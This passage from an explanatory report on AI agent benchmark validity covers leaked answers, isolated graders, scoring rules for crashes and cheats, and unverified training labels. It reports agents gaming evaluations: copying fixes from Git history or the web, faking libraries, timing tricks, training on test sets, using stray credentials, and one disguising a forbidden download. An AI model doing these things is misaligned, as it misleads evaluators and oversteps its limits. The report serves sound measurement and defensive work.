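SWE-bench and its successors are especially prone to leaked answers because each task is a bug that somebody has already fixed. Programmers usually track a project with Git, which stores all its past versions. To set up a task, the benchmark's developers rewind the files to just before the fix. If they do not also delete the later entries from the history, the fix is still on the agent's machine, and the agent will find it if it does a routine search of the history.

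*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes one such case, in a variant of its setup that kept the full history. The bug report hinted that something had stopped working. As a good programmer might have done, the agent searched the history for the original fix, followed it almost line for line, and mentioned the earlier pattern in its final message.

Several groups have measured the effect by deleting the later history and running the models again. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) did this for SWE-bench Multilingual, where the cleaning code had handled only the Python projects. None of eight models scored higher afterwards, and Claude Opus 4.7 dropped by 8.0 points. On SWE-bench Pro, *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 57.5% to 50.6%. The effect was much larger when the prompt told the model to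 inspect the history, with Qwen3-Coder Next scoring 21 points higher than on the cleaned tasks.

A leak of this kind also affected a published result. According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a third-party review, the developers of the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 first reported 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. They had used outdated images of the test environment that left future changes in the history. After re-evaluating the model in the official environment, they corrected the score to 76.2%, the figure in the *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026). The difference equals 26 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, although some of it may be ordinary variation between runs. The technical report lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9% and Gemini 3 Pro at 76.2%, so the 40-billion-parameter model ties with Gemini instead of beating both.

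### How much of a score is copying?

Deleting the history doesn't help if the agent can find the same fix on the web. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a study at Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer. An auditing agent read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, without knowing which ones had passed. The model had found the fix on the web in 57% of the attempts and in the history in 9%. It had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful attempts. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted web access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

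The number of solved tasks fell much less than the 63% might suggest. In the open test the model solved about 637 tasks, some 400 of them with a retrieved fix. In the sealed test it solved about 534. Unless these included tasks it had failed in the open test, it must have solved roughly 300 of those 400 without the fix. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report a similar pattern. A frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks, and it still passed 237 of them after they blocked GitHub.

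Opus 4.8 would score 87% if every retrieved fix counted as a success and about 32% if every one counted as a failure. Neither is close to the 73% it scored when it could not retrieve fixes, which suggests that a model that looks up an answer could often have worked it out. Reading the transcripts is a good way to discover a leak, but measuring its effect requires running the tasks again with the leak closed.

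The effect also differs between models, so a leak can change their order. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 scored 79.2% in Cursor's open test, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting with 76.3%. In the sealed test, Composer scored 71.6% and Opus 76.1%. NIST points out that loopholes in effect penalise the models that keep closest to the intent of the instructions. Here the penalty was enough to put the better model second. (Cursor published this result against its own model, although it also has an interest in promoting its private benchmark, CursorBench.)

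No fixed correction applies to a given model either. Jain found a gap of less than one point for Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, whereas *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* found a gap of almost seven points from the history alone. Differences in prompts and agent software are a likely reason. Jain notes that the model tried to find the answer more often when the prompt told it to keep working without stopping.

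### Closing the leaks

Epoch AI keeps agents from finding leaked answers by running SWE-bench Verified without network access and removing all history from after the date of the original issue. This is harder when agents need the network to install software, as they often do. CAISI had allowed internet access for that purpose, and o3 used a package manager to install the latest version of the library and read the corrected code. Cursor permits connections only to approved package registries, which stops general web searches but might still let an agent download the corrected code as o3 did. Dan and colleagues cut off all network access except the connection to the model.

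Blocking web access also prevents agents from opening the links and images in some issue descriptions, as *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) acknowledges. The paper blocks access anyway because it considers leakage the more serious risk. It also forbids commands that display the history. Where it cannot disable them, it marks a successful run as failed if the agent used one. That rule is easy to apply, but it also fails agents that glanced at the history and then fixed the bug by themselves. Opus 4.8 could apparently solve the 300 or so tasks either way, so this looks like a real source of false negatives. Deleting the later history before the run avoids the problem.

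Credentials can also leak answers, and they are easier to overlook than web access. *SlackBench* (2026), a benchmark of collaborative software projects, gave agents an access token that also opened the private repository with the reference answers. In rare cases, agents went directly to that repository and took the answers. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports an agent that accidentally destroyed the data in a damaged database it had to recover. It then noticed an access token in its environment, found the task in the benchmark's public repository and downloaded the solution. A judge flagged 24 of that model's 500 passes (4.8%) as reward hacking. These were concentrated in 10 of the 89 tasks, so repairing a few tasks could remove most of the problem.

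The task description can give away the answer even when the machine has no network and no history. Dan and colleagues found 22 tasks in SWE-bench Pro whose instructions revealed details of the tests or the solution. One task's instructions specified which block of code to change in which function. An agent can hardly avoid this leak, since it has to read the instructions.

### Graders that share the agent's workspace

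The original SWE-bench Pro harness graded each patch in the same sandbox (an isolated computing environment) where the agent had just worked. The verifier restored the test files first, so editing them achieved nothing, but it did not restore the programs that run the tests or the libraries they load. Dan and colleagues demonstrated this weakness with a scripted agent that received full marks by replacing one of the programs the verifier relied on, without changing any source code.

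Real agents got false passes in a less blatant way. After Dan and colleagues closed the network to block leaked answers, some agents tried to download a library and could not. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and Inkling each responded on at least one task by faking the missing library or altering the stored copies of existing ones. They may only have been trying to get their code to run. The tests passed in the agent's altered sandbox, but the submitted patch did not include the alterations, so it would have failed for a user who applied it elsewhere.

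Dan and colleagues now copy only the patch into a fresh environment and run the tests there, which made all these fake passes fail. This does not detect a fake library inside the patch itself, so they also inspect patches for signs of one.

A shared workspace can also harm honest agents. The verifier sometimes had to update a sample file that the agent had already edited as part of a correct solution. The update then failed, which made the whole run fail. Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost a combined 44 runs this way. No runs were lost this way with the better-protected verifier, which restores those files first. Isolating the grader is therefore worthwhile even for a developer who fully trusts the agent.

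### Testing the two defences separately

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured which protections stop which kinds of cheating. Agents had to improve a machine-learning model for credit risk, image recognition or sentiment classification. The workspace contained the scoring script and the test data, so an agent could cheat by rewriting the script or training the model on the test data.

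One defence calculates the score with a clean copy of the script, stored outside the workspace. The other blocks access to the test data during training. Atinafu and Cohen tested four conditions: each defence alone, both together, and neither. In each condition, a scripted attacker made 120 runs with each of two language models and attempted both kinds of cheating in every run. Two ordinary agents, whose prompt told them only to improve the score, made 240 runs per condition with each model.

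| Defence | Attacker alters the score | Attacker trains on test data | Ordinary runs compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Score calculated outside | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each defence blocked one route completely but gave no protection against the other. The zeros for outside scoring follow from the design, since a rewritten script no longer affects the score. The detectors raised no false alarms in 960 control runs in which the agent changed nothing.

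The 50% in the last column is harder to interpret because Atinafu and Cohen combine the two ordinary agents. Each agent made the same number of runs, so the figure could mean that one altered the scoring in every run and the other never did. The language models, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 with 7 billion, were also small and old, so the figure doesn't show how often current agents tamper with a grader. According to the logs, no ordinary agent read the test data during training, but the logging can miss files that an agent opens through a separate program.

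With outside scoring, the ordinary agents' median run took 25% to 31% longer. In the control runs, applying both defences added only about 2%.

### A stopwatch and a test set

Claude Mythos Preview, a far more capable model, found both kinds of weakness in Anthropic's own evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a task in which the model had to speed up a program for training language models. The score was the speed-up inside a timed section. Mythos Preview noticed a function that ran outside that section and moved all the relevant computation into it, so the timed section did little except look up the result.

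Suppose the original program takes 100 seconds, and the agent moves 90 seconds of work outside the timed section. The timer correctly records 10 seconds, so the score is a tenfold speed-up, even though the whole program still takes 100 seconds. This happens because the agent can choose which part of the program is timed. Timing the entire program would have prevented it.

In another task, the model had to forecast a time series. It found the grader's test set and trained its forecasting model on that data. Anthropic had not seen either trick in these evaluations before. It excluded the trials that failed its validation checks from the final scores, and people reviewed every trial with a top score.

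The same document describes a case from ordinary work in which the model altered nothing. After optimising some code for a user, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code in the hope of a lucky time. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded an outlier of 7.473 as a new best. This is the same winner's luck that arises from noisy scores, except that the agent decides how many runs to make. A grader that accepts the best time an agent reports has the same weakness, which it can avoid by running the final code itself a fixed number of times.

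### Clinical data from the future

Moving a file, blocking a connection or isolating a grader could have helped in all these cases, but not with the leak in *LeakBench*. Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build models that predict whether a patient will die in hospital, and let them choose which columns of the hospital data to use. Some columns, such as the length of the stay and the procedures performed, have no value yet when the patient is admitted. Using them is target leakage, introduced here by an agent seeking a higher score.

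Whether a column is legitimate depends on the moment of prediction, $t_{\text{pred}}$. If the value of column $j$ becomes known at time $t_j$, then its availability is

$$A_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t_j \le t_{\text{pred}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A column calculated from several others gets the lowest availability among them, so one late ingredient is enough to rule it out.

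In September 2026, Bao and colleagues told agents to maximise a score without specifying when the prediction had to be made. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each used at least one column unavailable at admission in all 10 of their runs. When the prompt added that the model had to predict at admission and use no later information, neither agent used such a column in any of its 10 runs. With so few runs, each agent's true rate could still be as high as about 30%. In a separate chat test, Claude Fable 5.1 avoided the unavailable columns even without the added instruction. The instruction had worked less well in August, when an older DeepSeek model still used forbidden columns in 9 of 10 runs and GPT-4o in 4 of 10, but the full logs of those runs no longer exist.

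The agents in the first condition broke no rules they had been given. They changed no files and were allowed to use the data, and the grader worked as designed. Bao and colleagues also ran a simple procedure, with no language model, that repeatedly adds whichever column most improves the score. It selected every leaking column in all 10 runs, so the pressure to use those columns comes from the score itself.

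The leak is easier to see in some scores than in others. On 430,731 real hospital admissions, the unavailable columns raised the AUROC by only 0.07 but the AUPRC by 0.38. The AUPRC averages precision, the share of flagged patients who die, over different cut-offs. Only 2% of these patients died, and when an outcome is that rare, precision can improve greatly while the AUROC barely changes. Someone comparing models by AUROC could easily mistake the leak for a modest, plausible improvement. Rewarding AUPRC instead did not help, because the simple procedure chose the same columns.

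A list of forbidden column names caught the leak in all 10 runs when the columns had their original names, but in none after the researchers gave them neutral or misleading ones. A check based on where each column came from caught the leak every time, but it relies on accurate records, so an agent that declared a false origin would pass. The main experiments also use synthetic patients, and independent clinical experts have not yet validated the rules that decide which columns are available.

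### Innocent searches and what a score means

A leak can therefore invalidate a measurement even when the agent has behaved well. NIST judges validity by whether the agent departed from the evaluator's intent, not by whether it broke a stated rule or should have known better. Suppose an evaluator allows web search so that an agent can read documentation, and one search result discusses the exact bug and includes the fix. The agent has followed its instructions, but its pass is no evidence that it could have fixed the bug alone, so the evaluator has to treat the run as if the agent had gone looking for the answer. According to NIST, the performance of models with search tools fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked their access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks.

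Intent does matter for other purposes, such as finding out whether a model respects limits. A developer testing for that should distinguish an agent that stumbled on a fix from one that used a stray credential to get it. In one of Dan and colleagues' runs, Gemini disguised a forbidden download as traffic to its own model's server. The network block stopped it, so the score was unaffected, but the attempt is still worth knowing about.

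One reasonable objection to sealing histories and networks is that finding an existing solution is a real skill, which programmers use every day. An agent that spends an hour reinventing a published fix wastes money. Jain accepts that some evaluations should give agents broad access, because they are meant to test how well agents use the environment of a real project.

If searching for existing answers counts as a skill, the score must be described as a measure of that skill. An open test of SWE-bench Pro measures how often an agent resolves bugs that already have a public fix. Every task in the benchmark has one, but most bugs that a company finds in its own code will not. Some of the searching also has no equivalent in real work. One agent in Jain's study obtained the hidden tests and hard-coded the error message they expected, which would not help anyone with an actual bug.

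A developer can make both kinds of score useful by publishing them together. Suppose a company expects a tenth of its bugs to have a published fix. If Opus 4.8 did as well on those as in Cursor's open test, and as well on the rest as in the sealed one, it would resolve

$$0.1 \times 87.1\% + 0.9 \times 73.0\% \approx 74.4\%$$

of them. The company's bugs may be easier or harder than the benchmark's, so this is only a rough estimate. But a buyer who saw only the open score would expect 87%.

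## Which runs count in the denominator

A developer runs an agent once on each of 100 tasks. The agent passes 50 and fails 30. The other 20 runs end in infrastructure errors, such as a crashed container or a model provider that stopped responding, so the verifier never gives a verdict. The success rate is 62.5% (50 out of 80) if the developer drops the errors, and 50% (50 out of 100) if the developer counts them as failures.

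Both figures rest on an assumption about the 20 missing results. Without one, all anyone can say is that at worst every missing run would have failed and at best every one would have passed, so the true rate is between 50% and 70%. The economists Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind for experiments with missing data. If a share $m$ of the runs has no result and a share $r$ of the scored runs passed, the rate $p$ that complete data would have shown satisfies

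$$(1-m)\,r \;\le\; p \;\le\; (1-m)\,r + m.$$

The gap between the bounds is always $m$, here 20 percentage points. It would be just as wide with ten thousand runs and the same share of errors, because more data reduces sampling error but doesn't fill in missing results.

*From Evidence to Action* (2026), which tests agents that use tools, reports coverage, defined as the number of scored runs divided by the number of planned runs. Coverage in its additional experiments was 99.5% (2,062 of 2,073 runs), so the missing runs could change the overall rate by only about half a percentage point. The paper also does not count an unscored run as a decision not to act. This matters in tests where the right response is to do nothing, because a crash would otherwise count as a correct response.

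Evaluators must decide whether to count unreadable answers in the denominator, just as they must with crashed runs. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models and found that dividing correct answers by valid answers instead of by all answers could change a score by up to 99.8 points. A gap that large is possible only if a model gives almost no valid answers but gets nearly all of those right. For example, a model that gave one valid answer to 500 questions, and got it right, would score 100% if only valid answers counted and 0.2% if all answers did.

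Sometimes neither denominator is right. One benchmark in the audit stopped a model's output at the first line break, which for Qwen3.6 came before any answer. Dropping the empty outputs would have left almost nothing to measure, and counting them as failures would have attributed the effect of a harness setting to the model. Letting the model finish, with enough room for its reasoning, raised its score by 85.9 points.

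### Errors that hit some runs more than others

Dropping errors is harmless if runs that would have passed are as likely to crash as runs that would have failed. Suppose a run that would pass reaches the verifier with probability $s_1$, and one that would fail with probability $s_0$. The pass rate among scored runs is then, on average in a large sample,

$$r = \frac{p\,s_1}{p\,s_1 + (1-p)\,s_0},$$

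which equals $p$ only if $s_1 = s_0$ (or if every run would have had the same result). Hard tasks can easily break this condition, because they tend to need more time, more memory and more calls to the model. The 100 runs might have looked like this:

| Tasks | Passed | Failed | Error | Pass rate among scored runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 40 | 10 | 0 | 80% |
| 50 hard | 10 | 20 | 20 | 33.3% |
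| All 100 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 62.5% |

If the crashed runs would have passed as often as the other runs on hard tasks, the true rate is the average of 80% and 33.3%, or 56.7%. Dropping the crashed runs overstates this rate by about 6 points because it removes runs on hard tasks from the denominator, while counting them as failures understates it by about 7. Averaging the separate rates for each kind of task corrects the mix. It does not help if, on the same task, attempts that are going badly run longer and so have more chances to crash.

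A team can check whether failed runs are safe to drop by reading their error messages. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of how a model's surroundings affect its behaviour, about 6% of samples failed to complete. The researchers worried that some model outputs might crash the environment, or that random errors might mostly hit longer runs. They found that over 95% of the failures came from external infrastructure, such as errors in fetching the model's access key, and that failures came in bursts during which every new run failed. They concluded that most of the failed runs had probably died before the model wrote anything, in which case the failures could not have depended on what it did. This is good evidence for dropping them, and much better than the label "infrastructure error" alone.

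The label can also hide an error that affects only one agent. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the agent program Claude Code crashed in Terminal-Bench 2.0 because some software images lacked a standard package. The AI company Z.ai fixed this and other problems in the environments, and reported that Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 52.4% to 57.9%. Dropping such crashes would have meant comparing agents on different sets of tasks.

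Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients leave a trial. If a drug has unpleasant side effects, the patients who finish the course may be the ones who tolerated it best, and analyzing only those patients will make the drug look better than it is. Intention-to-treat analysis therefore keeps every patient in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they took the treatment. The equivalent for agents is to keep every planned run in the denominator.

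The parallel with drug trials is imperfect. Doctors can often still find out what happened to a patient who stopped taking the drug, but a crashed run has no outcome to look up, so counting it as a failure is an extra assumption. Counting crashes as failures suits a buyer who would face the same crashes, but not someone who wants to know what the model can do on working machines.

### Passes that were cheats

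Suppose a review finds that the agent cheated in 10 of its 50 passes, for example by copying a leaked answer. The developer also has to decide how to count these runs.

| | Cheats count as failures | Cheats dropped | Cheats accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Errors count as failures** | 40% | 44.4% | 50% |
| **Errors dropped** | 50% | 57.1% | 62.5% |

The same 100 runs give pass rates from 40% to 62.5%, depending on how they are counted. An estimate of how many tasks the agent could have solved honestly also has to treat the cheating runs as missing data, since an agent that copies an answer might have been able to work it out. That leaves 40 honest passes, 30 failures and 30 unknown results, so the share it could have solved honestly is between 40% and 70%.

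Excluding runs in which the agent cheated assumes that it would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. An agent probably cheats more often when it can't find an honest solution, in which case the remaining tasks are easier than the full set.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, met an extreme version of this in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the task length at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. Task length is how long the task takes a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes.

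METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. *How to game the METR plot* describes the fit, which with task length $t$ and horizon $h$ takes the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

METR fits both $h$ and the slope $\beta$ to the data. When $t = h$, the model's probability of success is one half. To locate that point, METR needs some tasks that the model usually solves and others that it usually fails.

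METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one case the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

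| Detected cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several long tasks. Suppose a model honestly solves tasks of 1, 2 and 4 hours and cheats on tasks of 8, 16 and 32 hours. If the cheats count as failures, its horizon is between 4 and 8 hours. If they count as successes, there are no failures, so the data can't put an upper limit on its horizon. Discarding them also leaves no upper limit, because it removes the long tasks that could have shown where the model's ability runs out.

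METR's data were less extreme than this, but the upper end of the interval still reached 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Some of the uncertainty would have existed without cheating. METR (2026) wrote in January that its error bars were usually a factor of about two in each direction, and wider for newer models that solved most of its tasks. Understanding AI reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. But discarding the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated made its interval far wider than that.

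METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. Even the 11.3-hour figure could be too high, because any cheating METR missed still counts as success. Publishing all three results was more informative than choosing one, because it lets readers see that the rule for scoring cheating matters more than any other source of error in the table.

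### Timeouts and broken tasks in Terminal-Bench

An agent's work can still be graded when its run reaches the time limit, so a timeout is not a missing result. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, the verifier passed 11.8% of the timed-out trials it graded, according to Buchanan and colleagues. In those trials the agent had finished the task but had not stopped, perhaps because it was still checking its work. Automatically failing every timeout would turn these passes into false negatives.

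Time limits also affect comparisons. Over half of the failed trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% for agents running in Gemini CLI to 68% for those in Claude Code. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own agent software. Most of that gap closed when Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long. Counting a timeout as a failure is reasonable, but the score then measures speed as well as ability.

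In an appendix on how agents fail, Buchanan and colleagues kept only trials that ended in a pass, a wrong answer or a timeout by the agent. They excluded roughly 27% of the upstream trials, which had ended in errors such as sandbox crashes and provider interruptions. They chose this filter for that analysis, not as a rule for calculating leaderboard scores, but such errors can clearly be common in raw data. If an agent passed 60% of the remaining 73% of its runs, its overall pass rate could be anywhere from 43.8% to 70.8%, depending on how many of the excluded runs are counted as passes.

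Whole tasks can also be defective. Buchanan and colleagues found problems in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks and released the repaired set as Terminal-Bench 2.1. In 16 tasks the instructions and the tests disagreed, 12 had broken because something outside the task had changed, and 8 had problems with the environment, such as too little memory. (Some tasks had more than one kind of problem.)

According to the paper's abstract, the repairs raised accuracy by over 10 percentage points, but the average gain on the whole benchmark was smaller. Across all the agents, the pass rate on the 28 repaired tasks rose from about 35% to 48%, which adds roughly 4 points to a score over all 89 tasks. Individual agents' scores changed by up to 12 points, and some agents moved three places in the ranking.

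Five tasks accounted for most of the change. On one of them, which requires a single file that works as a program in both C and Python, the pass rate rose from 5% to 80% because the old tests had been rejecting good solutions. But pass rates fell on 10 of the 28 tasks. One of these had a faulty environment that left the verifier with no correct result to compare against, so the verifier had accepted outputs that its repaired version rejects. Someone who looked for broken tasks only among an agent's failures would have missed that one. In the running example, a developer who inspected only the 30 failures and excluded 10 as unfair would raise the pass rate from 62.5% to 71.4% (50 out of 70) without learning whether any of the 50 passes were also undeserved.

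### Three sets of accounting rules

Benchmarks that repeat their runs need a rule for each way a run can end. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on speeding up scientific programs. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests them on repairing servers, storage and databases. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with and without written instructions for a type of work.

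| | Infrastructure failure | Timeout | Slot with no valid result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accelerate Bench 1.1** | Replaced by a run fixed in advance | Scored on the work left behind | Replaced, except after a safety stop, which scores zero |
| **InfraBench** | Retried if it occurs before the agent starts | Scored on the work left behind | Zero |
| **SkillsBench** | Rerun | Used only if no rerun gives a valid pass or fail, then counts as a failure | Treated as a gap to fill |

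InfraBench has the strictest rule. It counts every attempt once the agent has started, even if the agent cuts off its own network connection or damages the system so badly that the verifier can't run. This prevents an agent from getting another attempt by breaking its environment, but an agent can also lose points when its machine fails mid-run for unrelated reasons.

Accelerate Bench tries to determine whether the agent or the infrastructure caused a failure. It replaces a run if a cloud job disappears, but counts it if the agent's program runs out of memory. The replacement's result counts, whatever it is, so nobody can keep rerunning a task until the score improves.

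Three of Claude Opus 5.5's runs did not fit either category. Anthropic's safety classifiers stopped them after flagging the work as related to cybersecurity or biology. Claude Code would normally pass such a request to an older Claude model, but Liu and colleagues' setup prevented this. Accelerate Bench scores the share of running time that an agent saves, averaged over 32 tasks. Opus 5.5 scored 59.4% with the three stopped runs counted as zero, and 65.6% on the other 29 tasks. Its score was 65.2% when Liu and colleagues imitated a fallback model by substituting Claude Sonnet 5.5's results on the three tasks.

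Sonnet 5.5 led with 67.4%. To match it, Opus 5.5 would have had to cut running time by an average of about 85% on the three missing tasks, making the programs nearly seven times as fast. That would be difficult but possible, so the order of the top two is not certain. Readers can check this because Liu and colleagues published the number of stopped runs and the score under each rule.

### Reruns and the best of several attempts

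Rerunning a task when a run ends without a pass or a fail can have the same effect as dropping the original run, even though the denominator is full and the report looks complete. Suppose that on one task an agent passes 50% of the time, fails 30% and times out 20%. If an evaluator reruns every timeout until it gets a pass or a fail, the agent's pass rate will be 62.5%, the same as if the evaluator had dropped the timeouts. A user with the same time limit would get a correct result only half the time.

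SkillsBench counts finished reruns in preference to timeouts, so its rates may be somewhat too high in this sense. It applies the same rule with and without the written instructions, which protects the comparison unless the instructions change how often runs time out. Rerunning has one advantage over dropping, because it keeps every task in the denominator. In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, rerunning the 20 errors would give a rate of about 56.7% if the reruns passed as often as the other hard runs.

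An evaluation can require many reruns. In the earlier version of Accelerate Bench, eight agents made three scored runs on each of 32 tasks, 768 in total. Liu and colleagues also list 349 runs that ended without a usable result, mostly because the model provider failed or jobs were cancelled. Some replacements continued an interrupted session with a new eight-hour limit, so a few agents had more than eight hours in total. The researchers used completion time, never results, to choose which finished runs to score. They disclosed all of this, which readers could not have learned from the scored runs alone.

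Rerunning a task because the agent failed it is a different matter. If an agent passes with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts passes is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

For $p = 0.5$ this is 75% with two attempts and 87.5% with three. A best-of-three score is a legitimate measure for a user who has a reliable way to recognise the good attempt. It is misleading as a success rate for an agent that gets one try, and if nobody can tell which attempt worked, choosing among them brings back the problem of selection by a noisy proxy. (Retries can also put false labels into training data when nobody checks the final attempt.)

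InfraBench reports that Claude Opus 5 completed 72.2% of its attempts perfectly and Kimi K2.7 Code completed 55.6%, yet each solved 9 of the 12 tasks at least once in three attempts. Best-of-three scoring would therefore rate the two agents equally, even though their reliability per attempt differs by about 17 percentage points.

The formula would be a poor guide here because attempts at the same task are not independent. Fable 5 had the highest rate, with 77.8% of its attempts perfect. If each of its three attempts at a task had independently had that chance of success, it would have solved about 99% of the tasks at least once. It solved only 10 of 12 (83.3%) because its failures were concentrated on the same few tasks. Readers therefore can't calculate a single-attempt rate from a best-of-three score and need both.

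### Attempts that nobody reports

A developer can also select which variants to report before an evaluation becomes public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* argued that private testing on Chatbot Arena, where Meta tested 27 variants, gives an unfair advantage to companies that can submit many variants and publish only the best. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, replied that it publishes scores only for models that the developer releases. It also objected that variants differ in quality, so choosing the best one is not just a matter of luck.

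Even so, the winner's test score contains some luck, and the votes included in the leaderboard determine how much of it remains. Suppose the winning variant's score was 20 points too high after 3,000 test votes, and the variant then received 9,000 new votes after its release. About 5 points of luck would remain if the leaderboard pooled all the votes, and none if it counted only the new ones. LMArena's reply is therefore convincing for scores based only on new votes, but less so for pooled scores. Either way, the report should include the number of variants tested, because readers can't correct for selection they don't know about.

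Evaluators can also leave out tasks without making a comparison unfair, provided they choose the subset for reasons unrelated to the results and use it for every model. Liu and colleagues removed three candidate tasks from Accelerate Bench because the verifiers gave every program zero, whatever the agent had done. Berriche and colleagues scored only 661 of the 47,910 questions reported for the SecBench benchmark because the rest were unpublished or not in English. Those reasons are unrelated to how well any model answers the questions, but a score on such a small subset may be a poor guide to performance on the full benchmark.

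A developer that compares its model with others on several subsets and reports the most favourable comparison is selecting its best result, just like a developer that tests 27 variants and reports only the best one. When few tasks are omitted, the score on the full set must be close to the reported score. Epoch AI scores SWE-bench Verified on 484 of its 500 tasks. A model that solves 387 of those scores 80.0%, and its score on the full set would be between 77.4% and 80.6%, depending on how many of the other 16 it solved. If half the tasks were omitted, these bounds would be 50 points apart and nearly useless.

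### Counts that let readers recompute a score

A reader can only try out other rules if the report gives the counts behind the percentage. For the running example, with some invented details added, a sufficient set would be:

| Count | Example |
|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 100 |
| Tasks excluded, with the reason and when the evaluator decided | 0 |
| Runs planned | 100 |
| Runs started, including reruns | 100 |
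| Passes with no sign of cheating | 40 |
| Passes judged to be cheats, with the method of detection | 10 |
| Wrong results within the time limit | 18 |
| Timeouts graded as failures | 12 |
| Timeouts graded as passes (included in the passes above) | 3 |
| Infrastructure errors before the agent started | 14 |
| Infrastructure errors after the agent started | 6 |
| Model variants and settings tried before this one | 4 |

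These counts are enough to reproduce every rate in the table of cheats and errors. Readers can also use them to apply mixed rules, such as InfraBench's practice of excluding only the errors that occur before the agent starts. Dropping the 14 early errors and counting both the 6 late errors and the cheats as failures gives a rate of 40 out of 86, or 46.5%. The evaluator should also publish the outcome of each run by task, since readers can't tell from the totals alone that all 20 errors fell on hard tasks.

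## Unverified repairs as training labels

An unverified repair can become a training label when a model proposes a fix for a bug, a weak check accepts the fix (or the model simply says that it works), and the developer's software records the run as "correct". Everyone who later uses the data will assume the bug is gone, though nobody has established that. A wrong label is harder to correct after training than a published score, which readers can correct if they have the counts behind it, because the next model learns from the label and nothing in that model can be traced to the faulty run.

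### How a run becomes a correct example

Developers of coding agents often build such data by rejection sampling. They have a model attempt many tasks, discard the runs that fail a check and fine-tune on the rest. For *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 2,438 tasks from GitHub in much the same way as SWE-bench. They kept 491 runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that passed the tests. Training on these raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%. For *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) created bugs by breaking working code. Their expert model passed the tests in 36% of 17,906 attempts, and they trained on 5,016 of the passing runs. In both datasets, a run counts as correct if it passes the tests.

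A repair loop sends error messages back to the model and lets it try again until the check passes. In *Agent2World* (2025), one agent writes a program that simulates an environment, testing agents criticise it, and the first agent revises it. If the last version passes, the whole exchange, including the earlier faulty versions, becomes a training example so that the trained model learns to revise. But models also write the tests, so a program can pass by satisfying another model's misreading of the specification.

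The harness makes smaller repairs that are easy to miss. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Arctic-SWE* that a harness often gives the model a hint after a malformed command, or silently corrects the syntax. If the run then succeeds, the malformed command earns reward along with the rest of the run. When they tried 13 malformed outputs on major public training frameworks, most still led to a working command. They now check the model's raw output and give no reward to runs with malformed commands.

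Sometimes no test is involved, and training relies on pseudo-labels, which a model assigns and training then treats as true. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model that there was a bug related to a randomly chosen function and let it make a change. They then asked the teacher whether the change matched the request, rejected about 2% of the runs, and saved the remaining patches as "ground truth". *AgentHER* (2026) starts from failed runs and looks for a different goal that each run did achieve, which two judges must confirm. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) warns that some of its 5,061 examples can include incorrect repairs because they rely on a verifier's verdict instead of a reference label.

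### Label purity

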